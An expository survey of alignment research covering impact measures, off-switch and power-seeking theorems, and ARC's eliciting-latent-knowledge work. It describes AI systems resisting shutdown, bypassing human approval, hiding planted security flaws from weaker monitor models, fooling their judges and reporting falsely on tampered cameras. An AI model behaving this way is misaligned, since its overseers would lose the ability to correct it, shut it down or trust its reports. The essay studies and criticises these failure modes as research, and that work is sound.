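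This was much better evidence than the gridworlds could give, but the size of the benefit was uncertain. The best figure, 28 percent of the usual damage, comes from the one task on which the researchers had tuned their settings. When they reran it on other random levels, the penalised agent caused just over half the usual damage. Most of the tests also used the same eight levels for training and evaluation.

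The SafeLife results also didn't fit the explanation from the gridworlds very well. One auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife and four or eight did worse, whereas adding goals had made the agent safer in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not say why. They suspected that the penalty might also be helping the agent learn its task, which would explain how a safety measure could raise the reward. The choice of λ mattered as much as before. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

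### The objections of 2019

Some researchers had doubted from the start that success in such tests would matter. Oliver Habryka, who recommended Turner for a grant, wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He endorsed the way Turner worked, but explicitly not the research direction. In 2019, Turner responded by asking other researchers for their best reasons for pessimism about impact measures.

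One objection was that an impact measure can't be neutral about values, because most physical changes don't matter to anyone. If a system chooses its auxiliary goals at random from everything that could happen in a room, nearly all of them will concern the positions of air molecules, and breaking a vase will hardly affect them. One reply was to limit the agent's perception so that it can't tell one arrangement of molecules from another, but then it might also miss poisonous gas. Another was to choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. This gives up neutrality, but choosing such a sample may still be much easier than teaching an AI everything people value. SafeLife didn't test the objection, since almost everything on the screen was part of the game.

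Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that an impact measure was unlikely to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophe) and useful at the same time. A measure strict enough to rule out every catastrophe without relying on what people value would probably rule out most useful work too. It might block a cure for a disease, for example, because the cure would change what a great many people can do.

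Turner's answer was to start with a large penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works if a catastrophe requires the agent to gain much more power than ordinary work does, perhaps ten times as much, because the agent would then become useful well before it became dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that there might be no such gap between useful and dangerous. The vase example and the gridworlds both have this gap, but neither is evidence about whether it exists for a system that could design new technology.

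Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested another way to get large benefits from cautious systems. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and a laser could deflect it. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim, each acting as though the other were switched off. Neither coordinate would change anything on its own, so each AI can give its answer and still count as low-impact. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other, and it requires people to know in advance what large effect they want.

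Turner also objected that an impact measure restrains only the system that has it, and lowers that system's performance. If many groups can build powerful AI and none can align it, every group has to keep the penalty high enough. The first to set it too low or remove it could cause the disaster that the others avoided. The SafeLife results are a partial answer, because the penalty sometimes didn't reduce performance there, though a more ambitious system would presumably lose more.

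Critics and supporters agreed that the next step in testing whether impact measures scale was to move from gridworlds to something like Atari games. SafeLife was such a test, and AUP did better than the sceptics might have expected. The other objections were about powerful systems in the real world, and no experiment of the time could settle them.

Even some supporters had stopped expecting to use the penalty directly. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger adapted the formula to check whether a system helps some people's values more than others'. AUP averages the sizes of the changes in different goals' prospects, while Hubinger's version measures how much those changes differ. If an action improves the prospects of three goals by 2 each, AUP penalises it, but Hubinger's measure is zero because all three benefit equally. Turner also accepted much of the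 pessimism about restraining advanced AI with AUP. He valued the research, which led to the power-seeking theorems, mainly for clarifying what impact and power mean.

### How the work ended

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Turner still thought it "cool" that preserving a single random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment, but regretted not stopping work on impact measures much earlier. In a reply, Krakovna agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and had also stopped working on them.

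Neither of them cited a failed experiment. Turner had become enthusiastic about a new theory of how people come to have their values, and had then lost hope in several older approaches at once. Turner admitted that the new theory "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to those approaches. Turner suspected that the earlier hope had been a way to avoid the thought that alignment might be impossible, and that proving theorems had felt good whether or not they were important.

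Turner gave a more specific reason in October 2024. Between 2018 and 2021, Turner had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained by trial and error in simulated games and on robots. Such an agent might know nothing about vases except that they blocked its path. Instead, the most capable systems learned from human language. A robot controlled by a language model might break a vase by accident, but Turner found it hard to imagine one taking a request to clean a room so literally that it smashed the vase to save time. Turner thought AUP might still be useful one day for making AI agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but telling them to check might be enough.

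This is a reasonable argument against the original use case, but it applies only to systems that misunderstand what people want. A system can understand what people want and still do something else because training rewarded it. The model that learned to impersonate the judge in Google DeepMind's experiments probably did this. Impact measures were also meant for systems whose goals are wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

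By the definitions used for the other proposals, experiments refuted several early impact measures, and researchers then dropped AUP. Experiments in the sushi, vase and box worlds showed that particular baselines and deviation measures fail. No experiment refuted the final version of AUP, and its last major test was its most successful.

### A penalty with language models as overseers

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), Overman and Bayati applied AUP's penalty to agents built on language models. They identified three weaknesses in the original penalty: it needs the best achievable value of every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

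In their method, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of the options is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker language models, then scores every option. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the default:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − q<sub>i</sub>(s, default)|

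The system chooses the action that maximizes usefulness minus λ times the penalty. This has the same form as AUP without the scale, except that q<sub>i</sub> can be any score, such as how suspicious a piece of code looks.

The system also adjusts λ after each action, based on an acceptable rate of harm, α, that the designer chooses. It observes the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and changes λ by η × (loss − α), where η sets the step size. If α is 5 percent and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harm settles at no more than one in 20.

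Overman and Bayati proved that this works for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. Over n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ<sub>max</sub> − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1) / n.

Here λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting value and λ<sub>max</sub> is high enough that the system always chooses the default. If λ<sub>max</sub> is 3, λ<sub>0</sub> is 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/n, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions.

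The theorem assumes that the default is always harmless, that the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other option, and that someone finds out after each action how much harm it did. Further results allow for limited delays and errors in that feedback. If the overseers can barely tell harmful actions from the default, λ<sub>max</sub> may be very large, in which case the guarantee will offer little protection for a long time.

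In the main experiment, a coding agent fixed real software problems, and the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Ten copies of a weaker model acted as overseers. With targets of up to 25 percent, the share of accepted solutions that contained a planted flaw stayed within about four percentage points of the target. The method also came close to its targets in text-based adventure games, where it reduced unethical choices and, at the loosest target, did not lower the agent's reward.

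Caution reduced performance more in the coding test. Without oversight, the agent solved 29 percent of the problems, but 55 percent of the accepted solutions contained a flaw. With a 5 percent target, it solved 14.3 percent, only slightly more than the 12 percent it would have solved by always choosing the default. The conflict Shah described between safety and usefulness remains, but designers can now choose the rate of harm they will accept instead of guessing at λ.

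The 2026 method uses AUP's penalty but leaves out the idea that had justified it. AUP was supposed to work because an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually does the same to others, including goals its designers forgot to specify. Overman and Bayati's overseers don't measure the ability to achieve goals, and the proof would hold whatever they measured, provided their scores separated other actions from the default. The system also becomes more cautious only after it has done harm, so Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, which were the main reason for inventing impact measures.

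## Can a correct theorem about AI behaviour mislead?

AUP used a penalty to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. Most objectives give a robot a reason to disable the switch because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a robot could instead have a reason of its own to leave the switch alone.

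*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a robot that is unsure what a person wants can do best by letting that person switch it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. These two well-known theorems are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the agent in the second pursues a fixed goal and learns nothing about it from people. The main critics of both accept the mathematics but question the assumptions.

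### A robot that asks first

The off-switch game is an *assistance game*, a model in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot therefore has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. In the off-switch game, the robot is considering one action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

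Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person with perfect judgement allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

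A person who makes mistakes changes the result. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth (10(1 − e) − 8e)/2 = 5 − 9e. This beats acting at once only if e is below 4/9. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot bypasses the person if e exceeds |
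|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 − 9e | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 − 9.8e | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 − 9.98e | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and found the same conflict between the robot's confidence and the person's mistakes. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Making every robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem either, because such a robot is bad at choosing what to propose. The switch is also the robot's only source of information about the goal, which the paper notes as a limitation. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

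### A sign error

Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked whether the robot would still be corrigible if its programmers had made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.)

Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that a sign error changes the robot's formula to 2 + 52θ, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

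The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, and the person's orders give it information about θ. But the risky action looks better to it in both cases, so nothing it could learn would change its choice. It takes the risky action against orders and then ignores the order to shut down. In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers their average payoff by 2.5 per game. No other outcome gives them more than 2, so their expected payoff is negative whatever orders they give. The original theorem doesn't cover this robot because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed the effect of wrong models as future work.

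The person can expect to gain again if programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The person orders the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, orders it to shut down. A sound robot then yields 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if a faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the shutdown button doesn't work. If designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, even a sound robot shuts itself down and does nothing useful. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if the route around the button lowers its reward, but fails if the route raises its reward even slightly.

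Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that shutdown works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

### Facts that only one side knows

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the robot's beliefs correct and the person perfectly rational, but gives each of them a fact the other lacks. In the main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

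| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0, so modern code is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75. The best possible assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the two share a goal and neither makes mistakes.

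If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision with full information and earn 2 on average. But Garber and colleagues also built games in which adding one possible message takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If the person knows the full version number, always asking would earn 7/6 on average, but running one type of code without asking earns 4/3.

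Two cases are simple. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, as in the original game. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. The systems people most want to be able to switch off are very capable and would probably know many things their overseers don't, so the first case probably wouldn't apply to them.

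Bypassing the person isn't necessarily harmful, since in the file example it raises the person's own payoff. It becomes a problem if the payoff leaves out something the person cares about, such as staying in control. The example refutes the idea that an assistant with the right goal will always accept oversight, but it doesn't show that the assistant serves the person badly.

### What a counter-model does

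Carey and Garber's group each built a *counter-model*, which keeps most of a theorem's assumptions, changes one, and shows that the conclusion no longer follows. The robot's deference depended on its being uncertain, on its having the right beliefs, and on the person knowing at least as much as it did. Carey's faulty robot is uncertain but still ignores the person. The assistant in the file example is uncertain and has correct beliefs, but it still sometimes acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had stressed the robot's uncertainty, so a reader could easily have concluded that uncertainty was enough.

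Machine checking would not have revealed this, because it verifies only the formal claim. A counter-model doesn't show how often the changed assumption fails in practice, and Garber and colleagues left open whether examples like theirs are common in the real world.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a more recent result. If every action that is best for a person's true goal is also best for some other goal, seeing one of those actions can't make an assistant certain of the true goal, however rational the person is. For example, someone who wants only tea will choose tea, but so may someone who likes tea and coffee equally. If the assistant starts out considering these two preferences equally likely, and expects a person who likes both drinks equally to choose at random, seeing one choice of tea raises its belief in "only tea" to two-thirds.

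### An assistance game in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game based on Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help by inferring the design from the person's actions.

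A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed or broke were mistakes, and each mistake lost it a point. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. With its help, a simulated person needed 179 actions instead of 245 to complete about the same share of the house, and the assistant built 26 percent of it. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant could recognise the mistake and break the others.

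This is good evidence that assistance games can work in a large environment, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence about the off switch, because the main experiments didn't include one. Breaking a wrong block corrects the assistant but doesn't stop it from acting.

The experiments also tested the theorem's assumption that people are broadly rational, and found that it described real people poorly even when they were just stacking blocks. Simulated people who simply maximised their reward predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than real players did. One of these simulated people resembled the error-prone but broadly rational person in the off-switch paper. Laidlaw and colleagues got better assistants by training them with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

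In theory, an assistant in such a game has no reason to deceive, because its reward depends on the person's true goal and not on the person's opinion of its work. But something has to calculate that reward during training. In Minecraft, a program can compare the house with the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest asking another model whether the assistant has completed the task. That would bring back the problem that the assistant can fool its judge, as the model in Google DeepMind's debate experiments learned to do.

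### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Some AI researchers have dismissed worries about shutdown as anthropomorphism, since a machine has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. Turner and colleagues set out to show that an agent could have a reason to stay on without any such instinct. They defined the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

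POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the value of state s under the best policy for reward function R, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average value of one random number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers. With three such states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

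The theorem compares reward functions by rearranging them. For example, suppose an agent faces two doors. The left one leads to end state A, and the right one leads to a choice between B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three end states. A gets the 10 in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four, so the right door is best in two-thirds of the assignments. If A is shutdown, choosing the right door means staying on. If that door led to 1,000 end states instead of two, and all 1,001 end states were equally likely to be the best, the share would rise to 1,000 in 1,001.

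The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes, such as staying in one state forever or going round a cycle. D contains a copy of D′ if swapping pairs of states turns every outcome in D′ into one in D. When D contains such a copy, and the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with the agent's other worthwhile options, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour D as favour D′. Programmers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could end up in other states instead, at least as many rearrangements therefore favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down.

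The result isn't true by definition. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because seeking power there is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues used the theorem to warn about real systems. They wrote that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They acknowledged that even very good trained policies are rarely optimal, and that designers don't choose rewards at random.

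### Optimal agents and trained ones

Turner later objected that both this paper and its sequel treated reward as the agent's goal. In training, reward determines how an algorithm changes a neural network, but the resulting network need not pursue reward. Suppose an agent in the example with two doors goes left early in training and collects a reward of 5 each time. If C is worth 10, the optimal policy is to go right, but the agent may keep going left because it has never found C.

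In October 2024, Turner was still proud of the mathematics but sometimes imagined retracting the paper, because he worried that readers might treat optimal policies as a practical guide to whether reinforcement learning will produce systems that seek power. On this view, the formal claim is sound, but the paper offers little support for the claim its warning depends on, that reinforcement learning will produce such systems.

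The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), had already dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. It covers any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a choice. A procedure is *retargetable* from X to Y if rearranging the settings can turn every choice of X into a choice of Y. If there are n separate ways to do this, at least n times as many settings lead to Y as to X. In the example with the doors, X is door A and Y is doors B and C. Swapping A's reward with B's or with C's gives n = 2.

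How retargetable a training method is depends partly on how well it explores. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere couldn't make it go there. Better methods can explore the whole level. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

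This brings the theory closer to trained systems, but the prediction depends on what the agent chooses between. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and four of them are fatal. A procedure that picks the move with the highest immediate reward will die under most settings, because most moves are fatal. The same theorem implies that a procedure that chooses among final outcomes will survive under most settings, because most outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli therefore still have to assume that training produces agents that choose by distant outcomes. They said explicitly that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

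### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that to show AI systems are likely to disempower humanity, one would have to prove that many of them would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It isn't enough to prove the much weaker claim that power would help with many goals. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

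Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish that AI agents would disempower humans. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could include saving whales. Keeping options open also needn't mean getting rid of people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

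Thorstad also offers a counter-model that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the right door still leads to two, ten of the twelve end states are in Dreamland. By the same counting as before, five-sixths of the reward assignments favour going there. By this reasoning, designers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad sympathises with the more plausible response that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument also relied on that number.

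This counter-model shows how much the theorem depends on how a modeller divides up the world. It weakens the older argument about coffee less, because that argument doesn't involve counting states. A robot rewarded only for delivering coffee gains nothing by entering Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little from rearranged reward functions about how a particular agent could have turned out. Thorstad would help an old woman across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes gives a reward function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system that prefers shutdown to harming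 humanity likewise need not be lucky to have that preference, because it would have learned something about morality in training.

That argument also depends on a claim about learning, that training will reliably produce decent values. Thorstad supports this claim partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model knows what people would want, but much weaker evidence about what it would do after training that rewarded something else. Neither this answer nor the number of reward functions is enough to establish what training produces.

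### The case for the theorem

The theorem did refute the general claim that an agent needs a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown, since agents in its model can have such a reason without one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had similarly refuted the claim that any capable agent with an objective must have a reason to disable its off switch. One model can refute a general claim, just as gridworlds refuted early impact measures, but it is not enough to forecast what real systems will do.

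A forum post, *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, defends the theory for clearing up confusion. The theory replaced a vague idea of power with a simple definition, which let researchers ask precise questions, such as whether the tendency grows stronger as the difference in options grows. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem largely answered that question. Someone else in the field reported often sending the paper to reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than an older, informal essay. Turner's regret concerns this same credibility, since a reader can verify every step of the proof without learning whether training produces agents like the ones it describes.

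## How do researchers judge a theory when no experiment can settle it?

Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot about an alignment proposal by trying to describe exactly how it would fail, even before anyone could test it. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how he alternates between two roles. In one, he proposes a training algorithm. In the other, he looks for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or costs so much more than ordinary training that developers won't use it. One such story is enough for him to reject the algorithm, even if the events in it are unlikely.

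A story about how a proposal would fail can itself be inconsistent. Christiano's example concerns *imitative generalisation*, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. In the story, the AI learns to simulate individual atoms and reads its camera data directly off a simulated computer, so it never needs concepts such as "person" or "camera". People could then learn nothing from its model about the things they care about. The story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. But Christiano found a consistent version, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but still alien to people, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

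Christiano gave several reasons for requiring that a strategy have no known failure story. It is quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it usually behaves. Theorists can work with very simple cases, since a good algorithm should handle those as well. They also don't need to predict what future AI systems will be like. He put the chance of finding a strategy that meets this standard at 25 to 50 percent. If one were found, he expected the evidence for its safety to be good arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, rather than a proof, and he expected a great deal of practical work to follow.

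### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the method to a single problem, known as ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit Christiano founded that year, published their report.

Suppose an AI system operates a vault that holds a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they would like best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so the information that the diamond is gone must be somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to train the system to report that information.

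The obvious proposal is to add a *reporter* that answers questions using the predictor's calculations. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

In the counterexample, two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

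| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | Gone | Safe |

Only the last case separates them, and developers can't include it in training because they would label it wrongly. If they include such a case by accident, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

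In the next round, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer and loses reward. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows, such as corrupting computer memory through an undiscovered property of transistors.

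ARC then considered giving people AI assistants that would teach them whatever the predictor had learned. It assumed that methods such as debate and amplification would train these assistants perfectly, but still found a counterexample. A network might learn to predict how proteins fold with far less computation than another network would need to learn to explain the folding to people. Assistants that could teach people everything the predictor had learned might therefore need much more computation than the predictor itself, and a developer who used them would fall behind competitors who didn't.

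To prevent quibbling, a counterexample counted only if the reporter's answer was clearly wrong and the model understood the question and had the correct information. The counterexamples show only that training could produce a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious whether training would find the honest reporter or the dishonest one. The counterexamples therefore refute the claim that these methods guarantee honesty, but they don't show how the methods would perform on a real system.

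In early 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for any training strategy that could handle all the counterexamples ARC had described. A strategy could win without solving the problem if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The published counterexamples gave entrants a common standard, which is unusual for work without experiments. However, a prize meant only that a proposal had survived the objections ARC had listed.

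### From stories to estimates

ARC had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards explaining clearly why it was hard. It has since stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its report. In late 2022 it turned to *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by treating the parts of a calculation as independent unless there is a known reason to think they are linked. A heuristic argument can be wrong, and someone corrects it by pointing out a link it missed.

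Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. It would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs of the model to see a catastrophe, but three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

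The connection with the vault is an idea called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Normally, the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If researchers had a formal explanation of these normal forecasts, a program could check whether it also explains a new one. It would not explain a forecast that shows a diamond because of a hacked camera, so the program could raise an alarm even if nobody understood the hack. But the ARC researcher Michael Winer admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has set aside most of its work on it.

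Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its internal structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. ARC requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may never assume that the inputs it hasn't checked behave like the ones it has. Suppose a network takes inputs of ten binary digits, and a simple analysis gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then tries 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would still treat the untested inputs as averaging 0, so its estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1. This rule would guard against a model that behaves well on every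 input anyone happens to test, although it seems to ignore obvious evidence in this example.

ARC's first attempt to state the goal precisely had a loophole, because the explanation of the network given to the estimator could simply contain the answer. The revised version closes this loophole by requiring the explanation to help with questions chosen at random. *A computational no-coincidence principle* similarly turns the informal belief that striking mathematical patterns always have a reason into a formal conjecture, so that researchers can ask whether it is true.

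Work on the narrower goal has produced a theorem about simple networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. To reach a mean squared error of ε² in a network with layers of n units, sampling takes time on the order of n²/ε², while the new method takes time on the order of n/ε² if the required error is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of compute used, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

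A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no learned knowledge to report or conceal. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for these networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. That step requires describing the structure that training adds, and Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He would consider it "a huge red flag" if that continued.

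Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* describes two bets behind its plan. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he puts at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Only an argument could count against an ELK proposal in 2021, but ARC can now measure whether its estimators do worse than sampling. Beating sampling on a random network is still far from solving the ELK problem of getting a report about the diamond.

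### Does the worst case reject too much?

The counterexamples in the ELK report assume that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of facts connected by probabilities. No one expects a real neural network to have such a simple structure. A method that fails in this imaginary case might work on every system anyone builds, but researchers following Christiano's rule would still discard it.

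Christiano and colleagues replied that a real network would probably do something like this at least some of the time, and that they saw no reason why messier reasoning should make honesty easier. They also worried that a method that works on AI systems about as capable as people might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to find another. This argument is a good reason to look for methods that survive the worst case, but a weaker reason to dismiss methods that don't, because it includes no estimate of how often the bad case would arise.

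Irving discussed amplification's problems with Christiano at OpenAI and was less worried about them. Christiano attributed this partly to a difference in method, since Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Debate fails Christiano's test because the ELK report gives a counterexample even to a perfect version of it. But in Google DeepMind's experiments with debate, training with a critic reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems.

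It is also unclear how convincing a story about an algorithm failing has to be. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked when such a story justifies abandoning the algorithm, since people had raised the main objection to amplification years before Christiano gave up on the original version. Christiano answered that he counts a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and that he had probably always been able to tell one in which amplification failed. By that standard he should have rejected amplification at once, but in practice he had seen it as an algorithm that needed changes.

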